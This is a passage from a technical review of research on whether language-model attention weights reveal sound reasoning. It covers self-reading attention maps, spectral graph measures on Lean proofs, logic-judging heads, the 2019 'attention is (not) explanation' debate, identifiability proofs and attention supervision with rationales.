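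The self-reading study describes a case of the opposite kind. In its trace for a puzzle about coloured cubes, the model went back and forth between 22 and 35 before settling on 35, the correct total, but it then gave a wrong answer. The attention map showed no diagonal. The missing diagonal did coincide with poor reasoning here, since the model chose 35 partly because 22 would have left some of the numbers in the question unused. The researchers say such mismatches are rare. The 12 correct solutions without the pattern would be a better test. If their reasoning were flawed, they would be evidence that the pattern tracks soundness and not just correctness, but the study doesn't assess their reasoning.

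The researchers also used the pattern to improve the models, through a technique called steering. They scored solutions on how steadily attention moved forward and how much of it fell on good passages, then kept the best-scoring 80% of the correct solutions and the worst-scoring 80% of the incorrect ones. They averaged the model's hidden states over each group and added the difference between the two averages to the hidden states while the model solved new problems. The largest gain on the three main benchmarks was 2.6 points, from 85.8% to 88.4% on GSM8K.

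Most of that gain did not depend on attention. Steering with randomly chosen correct and incorrect solutions already reached 87.5%, so the self-reading version added 0.9 points, or about 12 of the 1,319 test problems. Some of those 0.9 points may not come from the attention scores either, because the self-reading version also steered the reasoning and the answer separately, which the random version did not. With a simpler form of steering, leaving out the scores for forward movement lowered the same model's accuracy by 0.8 points, and leaving out the scores for content lowered it by 0.5.

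### Attention to the opening of the trace

The centroid describes how the answer attends to the reasoning. *Echoes as Anchors* examines attention within the reasoning, particularly to its opening, where models often restate the question. The researchers trained a detector that found such restatements in 71–86% of GSM8K traces from three models. They then compared 819 R1-Distill-Llama-8B traces that led to correct answers with 500 that led to wrong ones.

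In the last layer, the restatement received 13.69% of the attention in correct traces and 10.41% in wrong ones. Attention to the restatement separated correct from wrong traces with an AUROC of about 0.72, compared with 0.56 to 0.63 for attention to the original question, depending on the layers.

At 22 of the first 32 positions, wrong traces attended significantly more to the question than correct ones. Over the whole trace, however, correct ones attended slightly more to it, with 5.77% against 5.54% in the last layer. The researchers' description of successful reasoning as shifting attention away from the question and toward the restatement is therefore true only at the start.

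Correct traces seem to attend more to their own opening than wrong ones do, whether or not it contains a restatement. In the 334 traces where the detector found no restatement, the gap in attention to the opening was just as wide, at 13.28% for correct traces and 9.87% for wrong ones. The detector is right about 91% of the time, so some of these traces probably do contain a restatement, but too few to produce the whole gap.

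Trace length could produce some of this gap. A token that spreads its attention evenly over 400 earlier tokens gives half of it to a 200-token opening, but with 1,000 earlier tokens it gives the same opening only a fifth. Harder problems may lead to both longer traces and more errors, in which case wrong traces would show less attention to the opening even if the model treated it the same way. The gap remained when the researchers fixed the opening at 32, 64 or 128 tokens, but this does not control for the length of the rest of the trace. Length is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because a longer trace should also dilute attention to the question, which hardly differed between correct and wrong traces.

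In a separate experiment, the researchers took failed traces, cut them off halfway and let the model continue, either directly or after an inserted remark that it needed to look back at the question. The remark raised the share of correct answers from 15.85% to 26.22% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 21.34% to 29.27% for Qwen3-8B. It made no difference to a version of Qwen3-8B without reasoning training. Both conditions used the same problems, so difficulty can't explain the gain. The experiment had no control in which the model received an unrelated remark, and a prompt to reconsider might help whatever its wording, though on two harder benchmarks repeating the question worked better than inserting generic words such as "Hmm". These results are fairly good evidence that returning to the question helps a model reason, but they don't show that a low attention share identifies a model that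 has failed to return to it.

### Proofs as graphs

Formal proofs allow a stricter test, because a program can check every step. Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, used 454 proofs in Lean, a language whose compiler accepts a proof only if each step follows. He fed each proof to a language model and treated the attention in a layer as a graph, with tokens as points and links between them. The strength of a link is the average of the weights that the two tokens put on each other, averaged again over all heads. Noël then calculated four "spectral" measures, so called because they come from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph:

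- The Fiedler value measures how well connected the graph is. It is zero if the tokens fall into two groups with no links between them.
- Smoothness measures how similar the hidden states of strongly linked tokens are. It is 1 if linked tokens have identical hidden states.
- The high-frequency energy ratio, or HFER, starts by splitting the hidden states into patterns that change gradually from one linked token to the next and patterns that change sharply. It is the share of the total that falls in the sharper half.
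- Spectral entropy measures how evenly the hidden states are spread over all of these patterns.

Only the Fiedler value depends on attention weights alone. The other three combine them with hidden states, so their success isn't evidence about attention by itself. But an attention sink can raise the Fiedler value. If every token puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token and the rest on itself, the Fiedler value is 0.45, even though the other tokens don't attend to one another. That is within the range of 0.43 to 0.55 that real proofs had in one of Noël's experiments.

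To classify a proof, Noël takes one measure in one layer and checks which side of a threshold it falls on. His headline accuracy of 85–96% comes from choosing all three to fit the proofs being classified. Stricter methods give lower figures:

| How Noël chose the threshold | Accuracy across seven models |
|---|---|
| On all the proofs, along with the best measure and layer | 85.9–95.6% |
| By nested cross-validation, which chooses all three without the test proofs | 82.8–85.9% |
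| On one part of the proofs, with a single test on another | 73.6–83.5% |

Calling every proof invalid would be right about 57% of the time, and the signal still does better than that in the stricter tests. It is less clear what the signal detects. People wrote the 154 valid proofs and language models wrote the 300 invalid ones, so a measure that recognised human writing would do very well.

Noël ran two controls for authorship. The first compared 16 sound and 16 unsound proofs, all written by models. The Fiedler value in the final layer separated them with a Cohen's d of 1.30, meaning the group averages were 1.30 standard deviations apart, but the other measures showed no significant difference. In the second, he deleted steps from human proofs or swapped in wrong lemmas, and HFER rose with a d of 1.10. (Deleting steps also shortens a proof, which could affect the measure.) In the main comparison,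 d was between 2.09 and 3.30. For two bell-shaped groups of equal size, the best threshold would classify about 93% of proofs correctly at a d of 3, but only about 71% at a d of 1.1. Authorship may therefore account for much of the main result.

The labels are a further problem. Noël looked at proofs that Lean had rejected but his method classed as valid, and many were mathematically sound. In one, the task was to prove that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, and Lean had run out of time. He calls what his method detects "Platonic validity" and relabelled 33 to 51 proofs per model as valid before calculating his main results. Correcting labels only where they disagree with the method raises its measured accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, he changed 39 labels. Under the original labels, the method's accuracy would fall from 94.1% to about 85.5%, and calling every proof invalid would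 be right 66% of the time.

The corrected labels also differ between models. The number of valid proofs ranges from 187 to 205, although a proof's validity can't depend on which model processes it. Two people audited 51 of the relabelled proofs and attributed 64.8% to minor structural faults or to problems such as missing imports. Another 13.7% had run out of time. In a further 13.7%, the model that wrote the proof had reported that it failed, so some of the relabelled proofs were not valid in any sense.

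In Noël's larger comparison, the method separates sound from unsound proofs less clearly as the proofs get longer. The effect size (d) falls from 6.69 for proofs with one command to 1.31 for proofs with seven or more. Noël nevertheless suggests that the signal is stronger for complex reasoning, because the method classified all 12 olympiad-level proofs correctly. On ordinary written mathematics, tested with a single one-billion-parameter model, d was 0.78. The method classified 68.4% of these solutions correctly in a balanced set of 106, and 77.1% in the full set of 227, where always guessing the more common class would have given 76.6%.

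The best evidence in the study comes from proof search. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 candidate proofs for each problem, and the study compared ways of picking one. Picking at random solved 22.4% of the problems, picking by the model's own probability for the text solved 29.8%, and picking by HFER solved 34.2%. Combining the last two solved 37.1%. Neither human authorship nor problem difficulty can explain the gain, because every candidate came from the same model and competed only with others for the same problem. The result shows that HFER carries useful information about proofs beyond the model's confidence, but not how much of that information comes from the attention weights and how much from the hidden states.

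The best measure varied between models. HFER did best in several, while smoothness did best in Mistral-7B, the only model with sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. Noël concludes that the design of the attention determines which measure works. But about four-fifths of the proofs have fewer than 400 tokens, so the window would rarely have excluded anything, and smoothness also did best in Phi-3.5-mini, which has no such window. Whatever the cause, a threshold from one model gave roughly 50% accuracy on another, and Noël estimates that each new model needs about 50 labelled proofs.

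### Heads that judge an inference

An average over all heads could hide a few that respond to logic in particular. Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, looked for such heads. They gave models some premises and a statement, and asked whether the statement was true or false. Many of the questions used invented categories such as "numpuses" and "zumpuses", which makes it hard to answer from memory. For each head, they calculated a QK-score for both possible answers:

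S(answer) = q(answer) · k(statement)

Here q(answer) is the query vector of the word "true" or "false", and k(statement) is the key vector of the token that ends the statement. The head's answer is whichever word has the higher score. The QK-score is used to compute an attention weight, but it leaves out token positions and the softmax, so a high score doesn't imply a high weight. For example, if the softmax receives scores of 5 and 10 for two tokens, the first gets less than 1% of the weight.

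The researchers picked the best attention head on 600 questions and tested it on others. On problems that required five steps of a single logical rule, the best head in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 84.2% of the time, while the model's own preferred answer was right 63.0% of the time. The advantage was much smaller in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, where the figures were 99.4% and 97.6%. The result shows that some heads hold information about an inference that the model doesn't use in its output. But the models answered in one word, without writing out any reasoning, so the result is only weak evidence about whether attention can be used to grade a written argument.

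The heads were also unreliable on other datasets. Of five heads selected in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, three beat the model's own answers on a second set of logic questions, but another was right only 24–34% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so that head still distinguished true from false but with the labels reversed. One head in a smaller Qwen model was right 71–80% of the time on the second dataset but only 24% of the time on the simplest questions of a third.

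### Conflicting directions and other explanations

Other attention measures reverse direction too, as the QK-score does. The self-reading study associates diffuse attention with wrong answers, whereas Noël interprets the higher spectral entropy of valid proofs as a sign that their attention is more evenly spread. In his own tables, the direction varies by layer and model. Valid proofs in Llama-3.2-3B have lower spectral entropy than invalid ones in layer 25 but higher spectral entropy in layer 27. Smoothness is lower for valid proofs in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B but higher in the late layers of Phi-3.5-mini. In Lookback Lens, more attention to the source went with faithful text in some heads and unfaithful text in others. Without calibration, nobody can therefore tell from an attention map which direction means better reasoning.

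Several of these signals may reflect the model's confidence. The self-reading researchers interpret the diagonal as a sign of the model's certainty, and their steering raised the average probability of the model's chosen tokens from 82.8% to 84.1%. Noël suggests that his measures reflect how certain the model is, and describes some invalid proofs with low HFER as "confidently wrong". If so, token probabilities might provide the same information with less computation. In Noël's comparison, they separated valid from invalid proofs slightly better than HFER did, with an AUROC of 0.979 against 0.962, although HFER was better at choosing among candidates. The self-reading study does not test token probabilities as a predictor.

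Problem difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Easy problems tend to produce correct answers and short, tidy traces, which are easy to retell in order. In the self-reading study, the diagonal became less regular on harder mathematics problems, even in correct solutions, because the traces were longer and contained more detours. A fairer test would compare sound and unsound routes to the right answer on the same problem, much as Noël's proof search compared candidate proofs. Shuffling the steps of a trace would be another useful control, since it breaks the logic but keeps the words and the length.

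## The case that attention weights do not explain an output, and the replies

Sceptics argue that attention weights, even when they look sensible, do not show which parts of the input the model relied on. Most of the experimental evidence dates from 2019 and comes from small text classifiers, usually built on recurrent networks, which transformers have since largely replaced. But one of the arguments is mathematical and also applies to current models.

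### Weights that disagree with other measures of importance

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running summary after each word. Most of these experiments use a type called the BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions and produces one hidden state per word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and adds up the weighted states, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. Each text therefore has one set of attention weights, whereas a transformer computes a set for every token in every head.

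Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They trained models to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital discharge notes, to answer questions about a passage, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

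They measured each word's importance in two ways. The gradient shows how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the prediction after deleting the word. They ranked the words by each measure and compared both rankings with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

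| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, each word processed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (discharge notes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
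| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on about 69% of word pairs, where chance would give 50%. The much higher figures in the last column come from a simpler model with no recurrent network, in which each word's hidden state depends on that word alone. Jain and Wallace therefore suspected that the recurrent network caused the low agreement. The hidden state at "waste" can hold information about every other word in the review, so a large weight on that state is not necessarily a large weight on the word "waste".

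Part of the disagreement could be noise, since most words in a long review hardly matter and their order in any ranking is nearly arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, and add that attention might still agree with the other measures about the top few words. But noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than that between attention and leave-one-out scores.

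### Different weights, same prediction

In the experiment that started the dispute, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's hidden states fixed and randomly reassigned its attention weights among the words 100 times. In many texts the typical change in the prediction was tiny, even when one word had originally had most of the weight. For one hostile film review, the model put the probability of a positive review at 0.01 and attended mainly to the word "waste". Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

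Jain and Wallace also searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but keep the prediction within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts the search came close to that maximum. In the hostile review, it moved the weight from "waste" to "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. The two sets of weights would lead a reader to blame different words for the same prediction, and Jain and Wallace argue that both words can't be responsible.

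The diabetes notes were an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only weights similar to the originals. This is probably because a few words in such notes are decisive, and the model misses the diagnosis if it doesn't attend to them.

### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether the weights identify the hidden states that matter to the final layer, not whether those states correspond to words. In trained classifiers, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the final layer again.

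Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models attended to all the words in a document at once. Others attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. In this second group, the researchers changed only the sentence weights.

Removing the highest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one, as expected if weights reflect importance. But the effect was often close to zero, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84–90% of documents, depending on the dataset, even though documents in three of the four datasets average only four to seven sentences. This is partly because documents repeat information. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any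 of which is enough to classify it.

To allow for repetition, Serrano and Smith removed weights cumulatively, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision flipped. If attention ranked importance well, few removals would be needed. They compared the attention ranking with a random one and with rankings by gradient (how strongly the decision responds to each weight) and by gradient times weight. Attention often beat the random order but did much worse than the other two. In 10 of the 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient ranking flipped the decision with fewer removals than attention in more than half of the documents. In all 16, the documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1.

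This test somewhat favours gradients, because it sets weights to zero and gradient times weight approximates the effect of doing so. The comparison still shows that shorter lists existed than the ones attention produced. In the recurrent models that attended to words, the decision often flipped only after a large fraction of the weights had been removed, and the texts were usually hundreds of words long. A list of that length explains little to a reader, whichever ranking produced it.

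The results depended heavily on how far information spreads between words. Decisions flipped much sooner in convolutional models, where each hidden state covers only a word and its close neighbours, and sooner still in models that did not mix words at all. In the models without mixing, attention ranked importance about as well as gradients or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the recurrent network was the cause. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, but caution that the multi-head attention used in transformers might behave differently.

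### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but object to the experiments with substituted weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from its hidden states, and its parts are trained together. Substituting other weights by hand breaks that link, so the experiments do not show any actual model producing those weights. The search for substitute weights also had few constraints, since it could pick new weights for each review separately, and an average IMDB review has 179 weights that all feed into a single probability. Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests that use trained models instead.

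In the simplest test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether a task needs attention at all. They retrained the BiLSTM classifiers with every attention weight frozen at the same value and compared F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on a dataset about types of anaemia. It fell by 0.023 on IMDB, and by less than 0.01 on SST and two news datasets, 20 Newsgroups and AG News. Where equal weights do just as well, it is unsurprising that shuffled weights do too, and they dropped the two news datasets as unsuitable for the question.

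This accounts for some of the evidence against attention weights as explanations. The lowest correlations in the table above come from 20 Newsgroups, where the weights hardly affected performance. The diabetes notes, where attention gave the most sensible results, are also where using equal weights lowered performance the most. But the correlations on IMDB and diabetes were modest too, even though attention contributed to performance there.

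Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much attention varies without deliberate manipulation. They trained the same model eight times from different random starting values. On SST the resulting weights were similar, so the very different adversarial weights are unusual. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between runs, which makes the adversarial ones less remarkable. This variation is also evidence against the view that an attention map reveals something fixed about the text, since equally good models can produce different maps of the same discharge note.

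Their third test checks whether the learned weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They built a small network that processes each word in isolation and combines the results using attention weights supplied from outside. It was trained with equal weights, with weights it learned itself, with the BiLSTM's weights, and with weights from an adversarial model described below. These are its F1 scores:

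| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights gave better results than both equal weights and the small network's own weights on all four datasets, so they are not arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the weights measure the importance of words. But the BiLSTM processes the whole text before it computes its weights, so the weights could encode its conclusion as well as indicate the relevant words.

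Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, showed that this can happen. They added four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDB review. Their model computed its attention weights from the whole review but could attend only to these tokens and the review's first five words. In one version, it put 68.0% of its attention on "A" when a review was positive, and 93.4% on the other three when it was negative. The added tokens were the same in every review, so they gave no evidence of its class, but the way the model divided its attention between them passed that information to the later layers. The small network might have benefited from the BiLSTM's weights in the same way, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's test can't rule that out.

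Their last test is a fairer version of the adversarial search. Instead of picking new weights for each text, they trained a complete second model to imitate the first model's predictions while attending differently. For each text, it minimises

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷₐ and ŷ_b are the predictions of the adversarial and the original model, and αₐ and α_b are their attention weights. TVD measures the difference between the predictions, KL measures the difference between the weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards attending differently.

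The results partly support the sceptics. On IMDB, an adversarial model reached an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original's. On SST, too, the weights could be changed almost arbitrarily with little loss of performance. On diabetes, the adversarial model kept its F1 score up to a divergence of about 0.41, but at 0.646 the score had dropped to 0.690, below that of the model with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that alternative weights exist for some tasks and that this should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. They add that Jain and Wallace's search made such weights seem considerably easier to find than they are. The adversarial weights were also poor guides for the small network on every dataset but anaemia, as the table shows.

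### Why an alternative does not show that the original weights did nothing

Wiegreffe and Pinter describe attention as "an explanation; not the explanation". The distinction matters because different weights can produce the same output, so nobody can tell from the output alone which weights produced it. For example, suppose three tokens have the single-number values 1, 2 and 3. A head that gives them weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 outputs 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it outputs 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.9, which is also 2.

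If the middle value changes from 2 to 7 and the weights stay the same, the output becomes 5 with the first set of weights and 4 with the second. Both sets gave the same output on the original input, but that output depended more on the middle token with the first set. So finding other weights that give the same output doesn't show that the actual weights had no effect, only that the output alone isn't enough to determine what their effect was.

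The same reasoning applies to the trained adversaries. Each adversary is a separate model with its own hidden states. Two models can rely on different words and still make the same prediction for a review, so each model's attention could be faithful to its own computation.

Random shuffling is stronger evidence than a successful search. A search needs to find only one alternative among infinitely many, but if nearly every shuffle leaves the prediction unchanged, the distribution of weights made little difference for that text. The text itself may still matter a great deal, because if "waste" has influenced the hidden states of all the words near it, the model can rely heavily on it wherever the weight falls. In that case, a weight on a position doesn't show that the model relies on the word at that position.

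### Non-identifiability in transformers

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that the three-token calculation is an instance of a general rule. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and they showed that the weights are not identifiable when the input is long enough.

Suppose a token attends to n tokens, whose value vectors have d entries each. Changing the weights leaves the head's output the same if the changes, each multiplied by its token's value vector, add up to zero in all d entries. The changes themselves must also add up to zero, because the weights still have to sum to 1. That makes d + 1 equations for n unknowns, so if n is greater than d + 1, the weights can change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without affecting the output. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so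 a small enough step in any of these directions leaves them all positive.

In the example, n is 3 and d is 1, so the weights can change in only one direction without changing the output. The two outer weights rise by the same amount, and the middle one falls by twice that amount. Every set of weights on the line from (0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0.5) gives an output of 2. BERT, the transformer that Brunner and colleagues studied, has value vectors of 64 entries per head, so alternatives must exist once a token attends to 66 or more tokens. With 1,000 tokens, there are at least 935 independent directions. Later layers receive only the head's output, so the model's final answer would also be the same.

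The theorem rules out working backward from a head's output to its weights. The model still computes a single set of weights from its queries and keys, and anyone with access to the model can read them directly. The theorem also doesn't show that the alternative weights look very different from the originals. For short inputs, the weights are identifiable, but that doesn't guarantee that they explain the prediction faithfully. A binary classifier's prediction is a single number, so several sets of weights can lead to the same prediction even if each gives the head a different output.

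Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out a gap in the proof. A model can produce an alternative set of weights only if some queries and keys yield it, and short query and key vectors limit which tables of scores a head can compute. They constructed 1,000 alternatives for each of a sample of IMDB reviews with 66 to 128 tokens, and their head could not have produced any of them. This doesn't prove that no attainable alternative exists, because they generated the alternatives at random, and a random table of weights almost never has the structure that short queries and keys impose. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the original theorem suggests but still not reliably unique.

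Looking at many inputs instead of one also narrows the possibilities. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) proves that, under generic conditions, the behaviour of a stack of attention layers over its possible inputs determines its score matrices, which combine the query and key matrices of each layer. This fits the example, where changing one value was enough to tell the two sets of weights apart.

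Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention as a remedy. It subtracts the part of the weights that has no influence on the head's output. In BERT, the difference between raw and effective attention grew with the length of the text. Raw attention in the middle layers peaked conspicuously on the marker that separates two sentences, and this peak disappeared in effective attention. This suggests that much of the weight on the marker had no effect on the output.

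Effective attention doesn't show how the head distributed its attention, because it depends only on the head's output and the value vectors. In the example, both sets of weights, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), become the same effective weights, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). The third token now has the largest weight, although both original sets put the most weight on the second. The effective weights also don't sum to 1 and can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant, "efficient" attention, that is unique and still a probability distribution.

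### Why use attention at all?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued that participants in the dispute had not asked why anyone should use attention weights instead of attribution methods (also called saliency methods). Most participants wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and researchers had already designed attribution methods for that purpose. The simplest multiplies each word's vector by the gradient of the output. Gradients can be close to zero when a model is very confident, so integrated gradients averages them along a path from a blank input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backward through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Occlusion blanks out a word and measures the change in the output.

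These methods usually cover the whole path from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one point along it, where the hidden states may already contain information from other words. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, because a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They limit their argument to developers who need a faithful account of a model. Attention may help other users, and they cite an experiment in which people finished a task faster using attention trained on human markings.

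Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that attribution methods also have problems. Blanking out a word produces a text unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the input is strange rather than because the word was important. Scores for individual words also can't express how words work in combination, as in "not good".

In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a review of the literature that followed the 2019 papers, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) report that Neely and colleagues compared several attribution methods with one another and with attention, and found only slight agreement among any of them. A low correlation between attention and one of these methods therefore doesn't show that attention is unfaithful. This weakens the one part of the sceptical case that Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted. It gives attention little support, however, because disagreement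 among the other methods doesn't show that attention is faithful.

Bibal and colleagues also found that the answer depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues found that changing the attention weights made little difference when a model classified a single text, but badly damaged translation and the comparison of two sentences. The original dispute relied mostly on single-text classification, where attention matters least. People in the Vashishth study strongly agreed that the most attended words were relevant, but their agreement shows only that attention gives a plausible explanation, not that the explanation is faithful. Pruthi and colleagues showed how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ by training models to put little attention weight on gendered words while still using those words to make predictions.

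Bibal and colleagues argue that attention is worth bothering with because models already have it and because the dispute has led to methods for making it more faithful. Neither reason justifies trusting the weights of an ordinary model. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the dispute neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable, and that no theory settles the question.

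### What carries over to current language models

The numbers from 2019 don't apply to language models. The models tested then had one or two attention layers, and most of them chose among two to ten classes. A language model has many layers of heads and chooses each token from a large vocabulary, so it is harder to change the weights without changing some part of the output. The argument that attribution methods take little compute is also weaker for language models. Explaining a prediction with gradients takes a backward pass. A classifier makes one prediction per text, but a language model makes one for every token it writes, so explaining 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 backward passes.

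Non-identifiability does carry over, and longer prompts make it worse. If a head's value vectors have 128 entries and a token attends to 10,000 others, there are at least 9,871 independent ways to change the weights without affecting the head's output. The mixing of information between words also carries over, because each transformer layer after the first attends to vectors that earlier layers have mixed.

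Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) also repeated the comparison with fixed weights on transformers in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*. They replaced the attention weights of pretrained language models with constants, the average weights over many inputs. When they fixed every head, performance fell by only 8% on average. Fixing half of the heads reduced performance little or not at all, so a map of those heads' weights on a particular text would explain almost nothing about the result for that text. Better models lost more performance, however, so current models may depend more on attention that adapts to the input than these results suggest.

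In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether extra attention changes what a language model does. In GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters, they added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax. Other experiments had suggested that these tokens help a model keep track of context. The average weight on the tokens rose by 16–24% in the models where they report it. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model and may have become worse in the larger Llama model. In OPT, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

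They conclude that such tokens contribute through their hidden states and not through the attention they receive. The experiment does not establish this, because a head can pass on a hidden state's contents only by attending to it. The result does show that more attention to a useful token does not necessarily make it more useful, but the evidence for even this is limited. They ran the Llama models with only two random seeds each. They also confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, but the tokens that showed no benefit were 40 to 90 positions back.

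Since 2019, many researchers have stopped treating attention maps as explanations in themselves. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a shift toward using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by switching off attention heads.

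## The case for training attention toward marked evidence

Attention supervision changes a model's attention weights to improve its answers. It succeeds if the trained model answers better, even if the weights don't explain any of its answers, so the sceptics' arguments about explanation don't count directly against it. Those arguments matter only if someone takes the trained weights as proof that the model relies on the evidence.

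### The loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. The ordinary task loss is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Attention supervision adds a second term:

loss = task loss + λ · D(target, attention)

The target is the set of weights that the developers want, such as equal weights on the evidence tokens and none elsewhere. D measures how far the model's own weights are from it, and λ sets how much that distance counts. A common choice for D is the KL divergence:

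KL(t ‖ a) = t₁ log(t₁/a₁) + t₂ log(t₂/a₂) + … + tₙ log(tₙ/aₙ)

where the t's are the target weights, the a's are the model's, and tokens with a target of zero add nothing. In the earlier train question, the evidence is the departure time and the journey time, and the ticket price is irrelevant, so the target is (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the model's weights are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the KL divergence is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If training moves them to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), it falls to 0.22.

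Suppose the model gives the correct arrival time a probability of 0.5 both before and after this change. Its task loss stays at −log 0.5, or 0.69. With λ at 0.1, the total loss still falls from 0.78 to 0.72, although the answer is no better. A falling total loss therefore doesn't show that supervision has helped, so developers have to test the model on new questions.

The second term can also be less strict. *A³-VLA* (2026), a method for robot-control models, requires only that the share of attention on the target object reach a minimum. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) supervises the attention of one dedicated token, which focuses the model on the relevant parts of an image before it reasons.

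### Early results with human rationales

The first supervised models learned from rationales, the words or sentences that people mark as their reasons for a label. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) trained two classifiers on 1,800 film reviews. Both gave each sentence a weight, but only one learned its weights from rationales. That one classified 90.0% of the 200 test reviews correctly, and the other classified 88.5% correctly, a difference of three reviews.

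Judges then compared the three highest-weighted sentences from each model. They preferred the rationale-trained model's sentences for 43.47% of the reviews and the other model's for 20.48%, and rated the rest equal. This comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness, and the judges saw only reviews that both models had classified correctly. When both were wrong, the rationale-trained model tended to highlight sentences that supported the mistake, while the other more often highlighted sentences that supported the correct label. Strout and colleagues had too few such reviews to be sure, but the less convincing model might have been more useful for finding errors.

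In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) also tested faithfulness. Their recurrent model read a sentence and classified how one person or thing in it felt about or affected another. They used the KL term above, with equal target weights on the words of the rationale. The datasets were MPQA, which covers opinions in the news, and GFBF, which covers whether one thing is good or bad for another. The model either found and classified the related pairs or only classified pairs already known to be related.

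| Task | Ordinary attention | Predicting rationales as a second task | Supervised attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPQA, find and classify (F-score) | 32.7 | 34.9 | 37.6 |
| MPQA, classify only (accuracy) | 62.4 | 63.0 | 68.7 |
| GFBF, find and classify (F-score) | 60.4 | 61.4 | 65.4 |
| GFBF, classify only (accuracy) | 80.4 | 85.1 | 88.7 |

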